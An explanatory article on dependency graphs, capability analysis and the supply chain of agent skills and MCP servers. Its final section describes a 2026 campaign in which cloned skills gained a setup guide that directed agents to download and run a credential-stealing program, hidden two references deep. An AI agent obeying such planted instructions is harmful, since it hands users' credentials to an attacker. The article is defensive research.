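| Mean transitive dependencies | 74.9 | 52.8 | 6.1 |
| Mean amplification factor | 24.70 | 4.32 | 1.50 |
| Median amplification factor | 4.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Highest amplification factor | 198.5 | 76.2 | 5.0 |
| Projects with a factor of 10 or more | 28% | 12% | 0% |

Maven's lead surprised Arafat, because npm is known for tiny packages that depend on one another. But for Maven, Arafat describes counting the dependencies needed to compile and run a project, while the npm count also includes development dependencies. These are tools for the people who write a package, and someone who only installs the package doesn't get them. Counting them raises npm's number of direct dependencies and may lower its amplification factor.

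In Maven, the number of direct dependencies is also a poor guide to the number of transitive ones, because a single package from a large framework such as Spring can bring in dozens of others. The correlation between the two is 0.196, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 50, so a Java tool with a short list of direct dependencies may still install many packages. In PyPI the correlation is 0.906, so a reviewer can expect a Python tool with a long list to install many packages.

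### Why npm has two averages

Dividing npm's mean of 52.8 transitive dependencies by its mean of 30.9 direct ones gives about 1.7, far below the reported 4.32. Both numbers are correct, but they are weighted differently. Arafat calculated a factor for each of the 50 projects and averaged them, so a project with one direct dependency counts as much as a project with a hundred. Dividing the means gives every direct dependency equal weight.

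Suppose one project has 1 direct and 20 transitive dependencies, and another has 39 direct and 20 transitive. Their ratios of transitive to direct dependencies are 20 and about 0.5, which average about 10.3. But together the projects have 40 direct and 40 transitive dependencies, a ratio of 1.

One extreme project has a similar effect on the npm figure. Its factor of 76.2 accounts for about a third of the mean, which would drop to about 2.9 without it. Of the 50 npm projects, 20 have no direct dependencies and so have a factor of zero. The median of 0.96 describes a typical project in the sample better than either average.

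### What an average npm package brings with it

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) examined the whole npm registry up to April 2018. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people whose accounts can publish new versions.

The number of maintainers matters as well as the number of packages, because each maintainer has an account that an attacker could steal. One developer may split a project into twenty small packages, which adds only one such account rather than the twenty that packages from twenty different people would add. The 10,000 most popular packages each relied on about 20 maintainers on average, but 643 of them relied on at least 100.

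The average package had about 76 transitive dependencies, excluding direct ones, or roughly 27 for each direct dependency. In Arafat's npm sample, the ratio is 1.7. Part of the difference comes from development dependencies, which Zimmermann and colleagues left out. The samples also differ. Packages that many others depend on tend to be basic building blocks with few dependencies of their own. MCP servers usually depend on many packages and have few dependents, so the low ratio in Arafat's sample is probably a poor guide to those written in JavaScript.

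The figure of 79 has its own weakness because Zimmermann and colleagues linked package names without working out which versions npm would install. If only some releases of a package need a particular helper, a graph of names can be wrong about what a user receives. *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees* (2022) criticizes the approach for this reason.

Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues (2023) ran npm's own resolver on data up to October 2022 for *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM*. The resolver succeeded on 696,419 packages. These packages had 168 dependencies on average, 95% had 636 or fewer, and the largest installation had 1,641.

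The two studies probably counted different things, so the apparent doubling of the average since 2018 doesn't show how much npm graphs have grown. The packages that Pinckney and colleagues resolved had 9.9 direct dependencies on average, over three times the earlier figure, which suggests that the count includes development dependencies. The researchers also excluded packages that had never been updated, to filter out abandoned ones. Their work shows that large graphs also appear when npm itself chooses the versions. They didn't count maintainers, so the figure of 39 is still from 2018.

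Large dependency graphs have many packages in common, so reviewing them is more feasible than their average size suggests. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting the 1,500 most depended-upon npm packages would reduce the number of unvetted packages in an average installation tenfold. Someone would also have to vet each new release of those packages.

### Two very different figures for Python

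In *PyPitfall*, Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025) tried to resolve every package on PyPI. They succeeded with 378,573, while 38.6% failed for reasons such as missing dependencies or an incompatible version of Python. The resolved packages had an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones, a ratio of about 50. Arafat's PyPI averages give a ratio of 1.5.

Repeated counting is probably the main reason. The 129.6 dependencies are "non-unique", meaning the researchers counted a package once for every route that leads to it. In the report-tool example, url-parser and everything it depended on would count twice, so the total can grow quickly when packages share dependencies.

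Mahon and colleagues' dependency graphs have almost 48 million entries but only 57,767 different packages. The packaging tool setuptools appears 7,329,798 times, or about 19 times for each package they resolved, although a Python installation normally holds one copy.

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a shared dependency of this kind. According to Arch Linux's *python-langchain 1.3.14-1* (2026), the July 2026 version needs three Python packages to run: langchain-core, langgraph and pydantic. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADK Arena* that langgraph also depends on langchain-core. A count of routes would therefore include langchain-core, and everything it depends on, at least twice.

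Optional dependencies may also contribute. Python packages can list extras, which users get only if they request them. IBM's *langchain-1.2.10 metadata and description* lists at least 15 for an earlier version of LangChain, most of them connectors to particular model providers. Counting extras would give LangChain many more direct dependencies than the three it needs. Neither Arafat nor Mahon and colleagues explain how they treated extras in Python packages, so we can only guess how extras affected the two figures.

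The samples also differ. Arafat chose 50 popular projects, the largest of which had 57 dependencies in total. Mahon and colleagues included every package that would resolve, so a few very large graphs could raise their average. The most common depth in their data is 1, which means a package has no transitive dependencies. A minority of packages must therefore account for most of the average of 129.6.

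Neither average is a good estimate for a particular agent. A reviewer who can resolve a tool's dependencies should do so and count the distinct names.

### What agent frameworks declare

Huang and colleagues compared 51 Python agent frameworks and found 1,223 dependency declarations, or about 24 per framework. They collected the declarations from several kinds of project files, so the total may include packages needed only for development or optional features. Only 35% of the declarations specify an exact version, and 25.5% set no version limit. Many of the frameworks share dependencies. For example, 38 of the 51 require Pydantic.

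The declarations are also incomplete. Huang and colleagues found 54 links in which one framework uses another, and 40 of these appear only in the code, so a graph built from declarations would miss them. In these cases, installing the first framework doesn't install the second, and the program fails if it tries to import the missing framework. On a machine that has both, the import works and the first framework can use the second.

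### How far down the graphs go

Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, measured dependency depth in data from January 2017, focusing on top-level packages, which depend on other packages but have none depending on them. More than half of these had a depth of at least 3 in all seven ecosystems, at least 5 in npm, and at least 6 in Rust's Cargo, where a quarter reached 10 or more.

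The researchers suggest that npm's graphs are deep partly because JavaScript has a small standard library, so developers use packages even for basic functions. For Cargo, they suggest the reason is that Rust was young and its developers were still building thin layers on top of one another. The measurements are almost ten years old, and the explanation for Cargo may no longer hold.

Decan and colleagues also found that half of the npm packages with dependencies had at least 21, counting both direct and transitive ones. This median is much lower than the mean of 79 that Zimmermann and colleagues reported a year later. Growth may explain some of the difference, but a few very large graphs also raise a mean more than a median.

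The 2017 comparison omits Python and Java because their packages could determine dependencies during installation, so the researchers could not get complete lists from published metadata. Arafat's study doesn't provide the missing depth figures because it only counts packages.

For Python, Mahon and colleagues report a mean depth of 2.3 and a maximum of 23. The deepest package is a curiosity that appears to encode the logic of Sudoku in version rules. The next deepest, at 22 levels, is cdk-sns-notify, a cloud programming package with 49 dependencies. The mean covers every package that resolved, including simple libraries that others build on, while Decan and colleagues looked only at top-level packages. Python's graphs may therefore be closer in depth to npm's than the figures suggest.

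### What depth tells a reviewer

The deeper a package is in a dependency graph, the more choices by other people separate it from the project. For example, platform-helper enters report-tool four steps down, through pdf-reader. Nobody working on report-tool decided to use it, and they may never have heard of it.

This distance also makes a problem harder to fix. If platform-helper turned out to be unsafe, the developer could remove it by deleting pdf-reader from report-tool's specification. To keep pdf-reader, the developer would have to persuade someone further down the graph to act, or force the package manager to use a different version. Pinckney and colleagues note that npm's overrides feature allows this, but the developer must remember to remove the override later.

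A developer four steps away in the dependency graph can often change what an agent runs as quickly as a developer one step away, because long dependency chains do little to delay new releases. Pinckney and colleagues took the last update of each npm package before 2021 and tracked when it reached up to 50 randomly chosen packages that depended on it, directly or transitively. In 90% of cases, resolving dependencies afresh right after publication picked up the update without anyone changing a specification. They chose only packages that had been up to date just before the update, which probably raised the percentage, and a lockfile would have held the update back.

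A package's depth in a dependency graph does not show how dangerous it is. In 2017, the npm package co was a direct dependency of 2,507 packages and an indirect dependency of 51,497 others, more than half of which reached it only after five or more steps. That distance did not change how risky its code was, because a package has the same ambient authority at any depth.

Mahon and colleagues found that when a package's version rules guaranteed a dependency with a known vulnerability, that dependency was 4.1 steps away on average, compared with a mean depth of 2.3 for all packages. They suggest that vulnerable packages may be more common at deeper levels. But the comparison doesn't show that a package five steps down is more likely to be vulnerable than one a single step away, because large, deep graphs contain many more packages that could be vulnerable.

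The number of packages is a somewhat better guide. Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.495 between the number of packages an installation trusts and the number of known vulnerabilities affecting it, as one would expect if each package adds another chance of a flaw. But *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023), a study of Maven, reports that analysis of whole packages greatly overestimates how many packages use vulnerable dependencies, because a program may never call the flawed function.

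That reassurance doesn't apply to malicious code that runs at installation or on import. A reviewer can use depth to find the packages that nobody on the project chose, but to judge the risk, the reviewer has to examine what those packages can do.

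## How many packages can reach files, networks and processes

Reading all the code in a large dependency graph takes too long, so researchers use programs to estimate what each package can do. Their results suggest that many packages can reach the file system and fewer can start processes, but that applications use little of this capability when they run.

Google released one such program, Capslock, for the Go language in 2023. It lists the privileged operations that a package and its dependencies can carry out, rather than their known flaws. A reviewer then judges whether those operations fit the package's purpose. For example, a date formatter that can open network connections would deserve a closer look.

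### How Capslock finds a capability

Go code normally reaches files, the network and other programs through Go's standard library. Capslock starts from a list that assigns a capability to each privileged part of that library. According to Google, the list sets a default for a whole package, then makes exceptions for individual functions. For example, a function in the package os counts as general operating-system access unless it has its own entry. Chown, which changes a file's owner, has its own entry and counts as file access. The package os/exec, which starts other programs, has its own capability.

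Capslock then builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which. This is easy when a line of code names the exact function. But some lines write to a variable that could hold either a file or a network connection, so the function called depends on what the program is doing. According to Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do*, the tool handles such cases with variable type analysis, which works out what kinds of value each variable could hold and adds a possible call for each kind.

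With the graph complete, Capslock follows the calls through every dependency until they reach a function on the list. Suppose that report-tool, the earlier example, were written in Go, and that platform-helper ran a system program to identify the computer's processor. The chain would be:

report-tool → pdf-reader → image-decoder → compression → platform-helper → os/exec

Capslock would report that report-tool can start processes, and would show the chain of calls involved, so a reviewer can see which dependency to examine. In a sample report on a project with 45 packages, the ability to start processes came from go-git, which sometimes needs to run the version-control program git.

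A list of capabilities alone doesn't show whether code is malicious. Capslock found six capabilities in code from a 2022 attack that sent out environment variables and ran remote commands. Five of the six also appear in the report on the harmless sample project. The malicious code was suspicious because one short startup function had all six.

Capslock's categories are also broad. For example, file access covers both reading a file and deleting it. Each report applies to one build, so a function that exists only in the Windows version may be missing from the Linux report.

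### False alarms and missed calls

Capslock assumes that any part of a function might run. Google's *Caveats* gives the example of a function that reads a file only if its caller passes the value "true". Every caller then appears to have file access, even if it always passes "false". The analysis may also include types of value that never occur in the chain of calls it reports.

Such errors may affect the call graph much more than the list of capabilities. In *What's in a Package?*, Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues (2024) analyzed 34 Java packages and their dependencies with a simple method of building call graphs and a more precise one. The precise method removed 39% of the calls, but only 2.6% of the links between a package and a sensitive function. It still overestimates what can run, so the true share of false alarms may be higher.

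Analysis of source code can miss calls too. With reflection, a program chooses a function while it runs, perhaps by reading its name from a configuration file, so Capslock often can't tell which function it will call. Capslock also can't analyze C or assembly code, plugins, or other programs that a package starts. It reports the use of these features as separate capabilities, which gives the reviewer a warning. A package with such a warning might do anything its process is allowed to do.

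Reflection is common in Java. Rahman and colleagues found that five reflection functions accounted for 32% of sensitive calls in the 1,210 packages they examined. Their analysis counts these calls but can't show what the program reaches through them.

When the researchers' tool included dependencies, it also dropped calls to code outside the dependency graph. For example, the package spring-webflow handles web sessions through functions that a web server supplies, and neither the package nor its dependencies contain that server. Dropped calls like these reduced the number of web-request calls across the study from about 15,000 to 4,400.

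In *GoLeash*, Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025) compared Capslock with their own tool, which watches a running program and traces each request to the operating system back to a package. They tested five large Go applications, including Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. For Kubernetes, Capslock's analysis covered 880 packages and the runtime tool observed 441, but only 159 were in both groups. Across all five applications, Capslock covered 288 (44%) of the 653 packages the runtime tool observed. Cesarano and colleagues say the applications typically reached the other packages through reflection or plugins.

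Capslock also covered 1,056 packages that the runtime tool didn't observe. Some may be false alarms, and others may contain code that the test workloads didn't trigger.

### Results for Go and npm

Google's public website deps.dev shows Capslock results for Go packages. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that 9% of Go packages have a transitive dependency that uses os/exec, which starts other programs. A Go package is one directory of source code, and a single download may contain many packages, so the share of downloads that can start programs may differ. Packages are more likely to use the network directly than through a transitive dependency.

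Fewer than 2% of version updates add a capability requirement, so a reviewer who checks only those updates would have little to read. But a large dependency graph receives many updates, and at a rate of 2%, an average of one in every 50 would add a requirement.

An older npm study, *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021), found an even lower rate. It followed the 100 most depended-upon packages and their dependencies through 2018. Only 27 of 5,042 updates, about 0.5%, needed more permissions than the previous version. The study used just four permissions, so it would have missed smaller changes.

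These rates describe ordinary updates, and a malicious release may not need any new capabilities. *NodeShield* (2025) tested a system that limits each npm package to the capabilities it needs. The system failed to stop the attack in the node-ipc package because the previous, harmless release already used files and the network.

Ferreira and colleagues also estimated that, across the whole npm registry, 31.9% of packages needed no permissions and 58.7% needed the broadest one, called "all". A package needs "all" if it uses language features that could bypass the permission system, such as changing JavaScript's built-in objects, so the 58.7% figure doesn't mean that most packages run shell commands. Only 2.1% of packages needed permission to work with processes, compared with 15.6% for files and 4.7% for the network. The method was also cautious, and a manual check of 30 packages found that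 it had assigned "all" unnecessarily to seven.

In the more recent npm data, the inventories that *NodeShield* generated had an average of 78 dependencies and 64 capabilities, so on average at least 14 dependencies had no capabilities. npm packages in general may have even fewer capabilities per dependency, because many of the packages studied came from collections of attacks and vulnerabilities.

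### Java packages that do the same job

To compare packages, Rahman and colleagues first compiled a list of 227 Java functions to count, using Java's documentation, the fixes for 255 known vulnerabilities and examples of common programming weaknesses. They checked their method against 11 functions that several earlier papers had classed as sensitive, and it had found nine. An analysis can't report access through a function that isn't on its list.

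The researchers sorted the functions into 15 capabilities and defined a package's capability breadth as the number of capabilities it reaches. They chose 45 core packages, whose dependency trees contained 1,210 packages in total. Half of the 30,772 versions they examined called no sensitive function in their own code.

Packages with similar purposes differed widely in capability breadth. For example, dagger and spring-context both handle dependency injection, in which a framework creates the objects that code needs and passes them in, but dagger had a breadth of 0 and spring-context had a breadth of 10. Among web frameworks, breadth ranged from 0 to 13. The researchers attribute such differences to packages' designs and extra features, among other causes.

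A breadth of 10 is less alarming than it may sound, because the 15 capabilities include encryption and reading system settings, and writing to a log counts as file output. Most of spring-context's sensitive calls are to reflection, which frameworks commonly use for legitimate purposes. A developer choosing between the two packages would still learn from their breadth that one needs far more access than the other.

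Dependencies accounted for about 70% of the sensitive calls in core packages. On average, a version of a core package made 72 calls in its own code, and its dependencies added 168. The package's developers may not have written the code in those dependencies.

That percentage counts repeated calls to the same function. In a smaller comparison that counted each function once per package, dependencies contributed between 45% and 61%, depending on the tool. The higher figure comes from a tool that treats every public function in a dependency as callable, even if the package never calls it.

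Packages in npm also inherit much of their access. Ferreira and colleagues found that 21.9% of packages needed the "all" permission for their own code, and another 36.8% needed it only because of their dependencies.

Developers may not expect this access. When Rahman and colleagues showed their results to 110 developers, one was surprised that jackson-core, a package for reading and writing structured data, could interact with the network.

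### Reachable and exercised capability

A capability is reachable if the code contains a possible route to the operation, and exercised if the program performs it during a run. Amusuo and colleagues measured both in their study of nine Java applications. They found reachable capabilities by searching each dependency's own code for sensitive calls. They also searched the code of more than 4,000 popular Java libraries for reachable capabilities.

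| Operation | Popular libraries that can do it directly | Dependencies that could do it | Dependencies that did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 33% | 46 of 103 | 4 |
| Writing files | 28% | 46 of 103 | 1 |
| Connecting to the network | 12% | 6 of 103 | 0 |
| Running shell commands | 9% | 15 of 103 | 0 |

Packages in these applications therefore rarely exercised capabilities. In Kubernetes, however, Cesarano and colleagues recorded a median of three capabilities per package during a run. Their categories are finer and include routine work such as managing memory. The runtime tool also detects packages through their requests to the operating system, so it presumably misses many that made none. The two studies are hard to compare, but the Kubernetes result is a reason not to assume that packages rarely do anything privileged.

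A short run also leaves most code untested. *NodeShield* ran a set of ordinary JavaScript applications, sending just one request to each server, and covered 15% of the lines of code on average.

Longer test suites leave gaps as well. *FIKA* (Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) examined the places where eight Java projects call outside libraries. The projects' own tests ran 54% of these calls on average. The researchers then had a language model write code to reach the 1,465 calls that the tests had missed, and it succeeded for 609. Nobody knows whether the other 856 can run. The study doesn't cover calls between libraries deeper in the dependency graph.

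An attacker can also look for inputs that ordinary use never produces. The Java logging package Log4j had a lookup feature that could load an object from a remote website. Logging didn't require the feature, but it was on by default, and most developers who used Log4j didn't know it was there. It led to the Log4Shell vulnerability in 2021. A record of ordinary runs probably wouldn't have shown such a download, but an analysis of which capabilities the code could reach could have flagged the network access.

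Even the reachable count can be too low for a package with a security flaw. Amusuo and colleagues studied 118 serious vulnerabilities in popular Java libraries, 36 of which could give an attacker access to the shell. In 27 of those 36, they found no call in the library's code that runs shell commands. The attacker could make the library do something its developers never programmed it to do, because the process had permission to do it.

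Most packages have much more authority than they need. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) sampled 200,000 npm packages and found that the median package didn't need 79% of the capabilities its environment offered. This figure doesn't measure how often the package uses the remaining 21%.

The two 9% figures above measure different things. The Java figure is the share of popular libraries whose own code can run a shell command, while the Go figure is the share of packages with a transitive dependency that uses os/exec, whether or not their own code uses it. Neither figure measures how often a package starts a program in practice.

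The reachable count is the relevant one for unreviewed capability, because C(p) in the earlier formula covers everything a package can do. A record of what the package did in a test gives only a minimum.

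## The dependencies of agent skills and MCP servers

An ordinary package's specification lists its direct dependencies, so a reviewer can see at least the first level of its dependency graph. An agent skill isn't required to include such a list. MCP servers usually have one because most of them are packages, but a server can change between two runs of an agent while keeping its name.

### Where a skill's dependencies are written

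Suppose a skill called weekly-summary turns reports into slides. Its main instructions contain the sentence "get the text with report-tool". One of its scripts imports a charting package, and a reference file contains a command that installs a font converter. The main instructions also direct the agent to use another skill, slide-maker, for the layout and a Slack server to post the result. The skill therefore depends on three packages, another skill and an outside service, but none of the three files that mention them contains a list of dependencies.

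The official format for skills, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only a name and a description at the top of the SKILL.md file and has no field for dependencies. An optional compatibility field holds up to 500 characters of free text, such as "Requires Python 3.14+ and uv", but most skills don't need it, according to the specification. Scripts should either be self-contained or "clearly document dependencies", and the author decides where and how to document them.

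An agent loads a skill's full instructions when it starts to use the skill, and opens scripts and reference files only when a task requires them. It may therefore first encounter the font converter in weekly-summary halfway through a task, or never encounter it.

A package manager resolves a package's dependencies by fixed rules. For a skill, the model reads the instructions and decides whether to install the packages they mention. Two runs can therefore install different packages even if the skill's files and the registry have not changed.

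### A survey of 1.4 million skills

In *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), Jia, Zhao and colleagues analyzed 1,434,046 skills that they found through SkillsMP, a site that indexes public skill files on GitHub, and downloaded in June 2026. Their program searches each skill's metadata, instructions and scripts for dependencies. An installation command counts as strong evidence. If the text only mentions a package, the program checks that the name exists in a registry and that the context suggests a real requirement. It then traces the dependencies of each skill and package it has found. In an accuracy test, its results agreed closely with those of human annotators.

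In the study, 36.60% of the skills have at least one direct dependency. Outside services are the most common kind, at 22.25% of skills, followed by packages at 15.48% and other skills at 8.92%. Only 1.40% of skills have a metadata field that looks like a list of dependencies. A tool that read only those fields would find no dependencies for at least 96% of the skills that have them.

Names don't reliably identify skills. In the survey, 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other, and nearly all of these namesakes have different contents. An instruction to use slide-maker may therefore match several skills. The researchers' program also compares repositories and file paths to choose the most likely match, but an agent that has only the name may load a different skill.

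A skill that uses another skill inherits that skill's packages. Jia and colleagues report that 22.42% of skills with dependencies gain packages only through other skills. That is about 117,700 skills, slightly more than the number that use another skill and name no package of their own, so the figure probably counts every skill that inherits at least one package it doesn't name, including some that name other packages.

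The paper also reports that 71.87% of npm package exposures and 73.33% of PyPI package exposures come through other skills. An exposure appears to be one pairing of a skill with a package, so a skill that inherits a thousand packages counts a thousand times. The npm figure therefore doesn't mean that 72% of skills inherit npm packages.

The npm package rimraf, which deletes folders and their contents, is a direct dependency of 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 inherit it through other packages. A reviewer who searched skill files for the name "rimraf" would find fewer than a quarter of the skills that could lead an agent to install it.

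### How one skill reaches 1,754 packages

The skill windows-95-web-designer refers to three other skills and no packages. Those three refer to more skills, many of which presumably refer to packages, and the packages have their own dependencies. After following every reference, the researchers' program had collected 1,938 items, 1,754 of which were packages.

The skill has three direct dependencies and 1,935 transitive ones, so its total amplification factor is 645. Its package amplification factor is 1,754, the number of packages it inherits, because it lists none directly.

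The median package amplification factor is 0, so a typical skill in the analysis brings in no packages beyond those it names. The factor is 47 at the 90th percentile and 350 at the 99th. When the researchers inspected skills with very high factors, they found that many coordinate a workflow. These skills name a few other skills to do the work, and those other skills have many dependencies.

Skills can also refer to one another in a circle, and 30.41% of the skills with dependencies lead to at least one such circle. One collection about storing bitcoin contains 140 skills that refer to each other. A reviewer who follows the references from any one of them may have to read much of the collection.

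The figure of 1,754 is an upper limit on what windows-95-web-designer puts on a machine. The skill format has no way to install dependencies automatically, so an agent would have to open each referenced skill and run its installation commands. Designing a web page probably requires few of those skills. The figure also includes optional dependencies, which an agent may never need.

A reviewer still can't dismiss the other packages, because an agent with a shell and access to a registry might install any package the skill leads to, depending on the user's request. Testing a few typical requests would cover only a small share of those packages.

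### Malicious and suspicious dependencies

Jia and colleagues searched the same dependency graphs for skills, packages and MCP servers that appear in public reports of attacks or flaws, and for text that matches suspicious patterns. For each of these signs of danger, they counted the affected skills and how many of those were affected only through a dependency.

| Sign | Affected skills | Only through dependencies | Share |
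|---|---|---|---|
| Skills publicly reported as malicious | 194 | 26 | 13.40% |
| Patterns for downloading and running remote code | 6,097 | 3,888 | 63.77% |
| Patterns for stealing credentials | 1,189 | 812 | 68.29% |
| The package axios | 3,413 | 3,345 | 98.01% |
| MCP servers reported as vulnerable or malicious | 29 | 27 | 93.10% |
| Access to code repositories or issue trackers | 3,566 | 2,600 | 72.91% |

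The percentages are shares of the 194 affected skills, not of all skills surveyed. The paper's text describes 13.40% as the proportion of skills that inherit a publicly reported malicious skill, but it is the proportion of affected skills that do, 26 out of 194. Those 26 are about one in 55,000 of all skills surveyed. The other 168 show the sign in their own files, so a reviewer who checked only those files against the public reports would have found most of the affected skills.

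The researchers found copies of two of the real malicious skills, clawhub1 and clawbhub, in another developer's collection, where other skills could depend on them. They reported the copies to the developer.

Axios is a popular JavaScript package for making web requests, and attackers once published malicious versions of it. The researchers counted 3,413 skills that lead to axios, whatever the version, so the figure is not a count of infections. Many of the installation instructions they inspected set no version, so an agent that follows them gets whichever release is available that day. The figure is therefore better evidence of how far another bad release could spread than of how far the last one did.

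Pattern matches are even weaker evidence of malice. A command that downloads a script and immediately runs it matches the pattern for remote code, but many legitimate programs are installed that way. The researchers call the matches audit signals, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The 6,097 skills make up only about 0.4% of the survey.

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring unreviewed capability, because it concerns what a skill can reach, whether or not anyone has misused it. For example, a skill called activator-authoring-cli never mentions GitHub's MCP server but reaches it through another skill, check-updates. It may therefore let an agent work with code repositories, if the agent has the server and a working credential. Someone who reviewed only activator-authoring-cli would have no reason to consider that access.

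### The packages behind MCP servers

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected MCP servers from six marketplaces in the summer of 2025. It discarded more than half of the entries, mostly placeholders, abandoned projects and unchanged copies, which left 8,060 servers. Of these, 55.0% are written mainly in JavaScript and 38.3% in Python.

The servers rely heavily on the same libraries. Python servers often use pydantic to check that data has the expected form, and servers in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, use zod for the same purpose. Servers commonly use requests and axios to make web requests. Most Java servers use the Spring framework, which had a serious vulnerability called SpringShell in 2022. A similar flaw could affect a large share of the Java servers at once, although the study includes only 126 of them.

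Most of the agent frameworks that Huang and colleagues examined also require pydantic, so one malicious release could reach both an agent program and the servers it connects to.

Guo and colleagues counted only the packages that servers declare, not their transitive dependencies, so their study doesn't show how many packages a typical server depends on in total. Since 93% of the servers are in JavaScript or Python, measurements of npm and PyPI packages are the closest substitute.

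They also searched the servers' own code for sensitive functions and flagged 4,095 servers, about half. About 2,700 contain code for network requests, and about 1,410 refer to functions that run system commands. The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure for servers that may call sensitive functions, 11.2%, without explaining the difference. Either way, the search misses any capability found only in a server's dependencies.

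Many of the servers receive little maintenance. Developers had updated 40.9% of them within the previous 90 days, but 21.9% had not been updated for more than a year, even though the researchers had meant to filter out such projects. If an abandoned server's specification contains version ranges, the server can still run new releases of its dependencies, with no maintainer to check them.

### No standard place to list servers

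An agent program needs a list of the MCP servers to start or contact, and this list is the closest thing it has to a dependency specification. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers, most of them AI assistants. A language model classified most of the applications, and the researchers found its labels 96.5% accurate when they checked 30 applications by hand.

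The study found that 85.2% of the applications keep their server list in a file, sometimes alongside a database, while the rest use only a database. The file has no standard name. The most common name, mcp.json, appears in 30.7% of the applications that use a file, and mcp_servers.json appears in 12.8%. The application ChatMCP keeps its list in a file named mcp_server.json on desktop computers and in the browser's storage on the web.

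A program that audits JavaScript projects can look for package.json, because npm requires that name. A program that audits agents must be given the location where each application stores its list of MCP servers, and it may miss a list kept in a database. Majeed and colleagues attribute this difference to the lack of a package manager for MCP servers.

The file that contains a server's start command typically doesn't name the packages the server depends on. If the command has no version number, the file also doesn't identify which release of the server will run.

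Majeed and colleagues found that 62.8% of the applications they studied run an enabled tool without asking the user for approval, and 20.0% have neither an approval step nor a way to restrict which servers or tools are active. In those applications, a tool added by a server update could run the first time the model called it.

### Servers that change under the same name

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measures how often MCP servers change. It covers all 21,643 servers in the official public registry in August 2026 and their 72,606 version records, which go back eleven months. 8,900 of the servers had more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the next, for a total of 37,160 pairs, and noted any change in the server's description, its packages or the web addresses of its remote services.

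Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. Kraishan calls a change silent if every identifier stays the same while the meaning or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had made at least one silent change.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| New description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
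| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it seems because any change to a server's description counts as a silent change, even a corrected spelling mistake. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a new description. A new description may accompany new behavior, but the registry data can't show whether it does.

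The 370 servers that moved to another host matter more, because an agent program that looks one up by name may send its data to a different machine. The protocol has no way of notifying the user. Kraishan assumes most of these moves were routine, such as a change of hosting company, but neither the registry nor the agent program can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, and Kraishan concludes that a review at installation may be out of date within hours. This time is presumably measured from when a developer first publishes a server and is still fixing early mistakes. A server that someone installs six months later may change much less often.

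The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the census couldn't detect a server that gained a delete_repository tool while its description and packages stayed the same. It also couldn't detect changes further down the dependency graph. If report-tool were an MCP server, a new release of platform-helper wouldn't change report-tool's registry entry. The 51.1% therefore leaves out some of the changes that matter most to a tester.

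Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Corrected for false alarms, the share with a serious weakness was about 7.6%, and the most common was a network service that anyone could use without logging in. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that careless development may lead to both, so this doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses.

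The same search estimated that only 2.75% of servers have unpinned dependencies. This looks low next to the agent frameworks, where a quarter of the declarations set no version limit. But the search appears to flag only dependencies without any version constraint, so a range such as ^7.1.3 would pass, and the other 97% of servers may still install different packages at different times.

Remote servers may also disappear. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 41.6% of them gone three days later. Some may have been temporarily offline or moved to a new address. An evaluator who had tested an agent with one of the missing servers could not have repeated the test that week.

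### Cloned skills that became malicious later

A skill can also change after people have started to trust it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign from the summer of 2026 that exploited this. On July 2, an attacker copied the entire code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. Paperclip comes with a set of skills, and by July 5 copies of them were appearing on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by Vercel. On that day, the copied skill files were identical to the legitimate ones.

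On July 11, the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places. The guide directed agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program searched 127 locations for passwords, keys and other credentials, then sent what it found to the attacker. The skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The skills for planning and for managing agents referred to the paperclip skill, which referred to the setup guide that contained the command. A reviewer who read only the planning skill would have found nothing malicious, because the attack was two references away. The agent was supposed to open the guide only if it had to install or start Paperclip, so a test in which Paperclip was already running would probably have missed the command too.

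Zenity found the skills on August 1, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then, the skills had been available for about three weeks. The attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July, and other researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This is a single campaign, but it suggests defenders were watching the package registry more closely than the skill registry.

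The registry showed more than 1.7 million installations for this family of skills, but Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected. The total combines installations of several skills from one repository, counts repeated installations and includes those from before July 11. To be affected, an agent that installed a skill also had to follow the setup guide, at least until July 30, when the attacker added a script that ran during Paperclip's installation.

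Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove it from users' computers. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that people who installed the malicious skills have to delete them by hand. Jia and colleagues recommend a lockfile that would record each skill's repository and exact version. It would help users find affected copies, and a version recorded before July 11 would have kept the malicious guide out.

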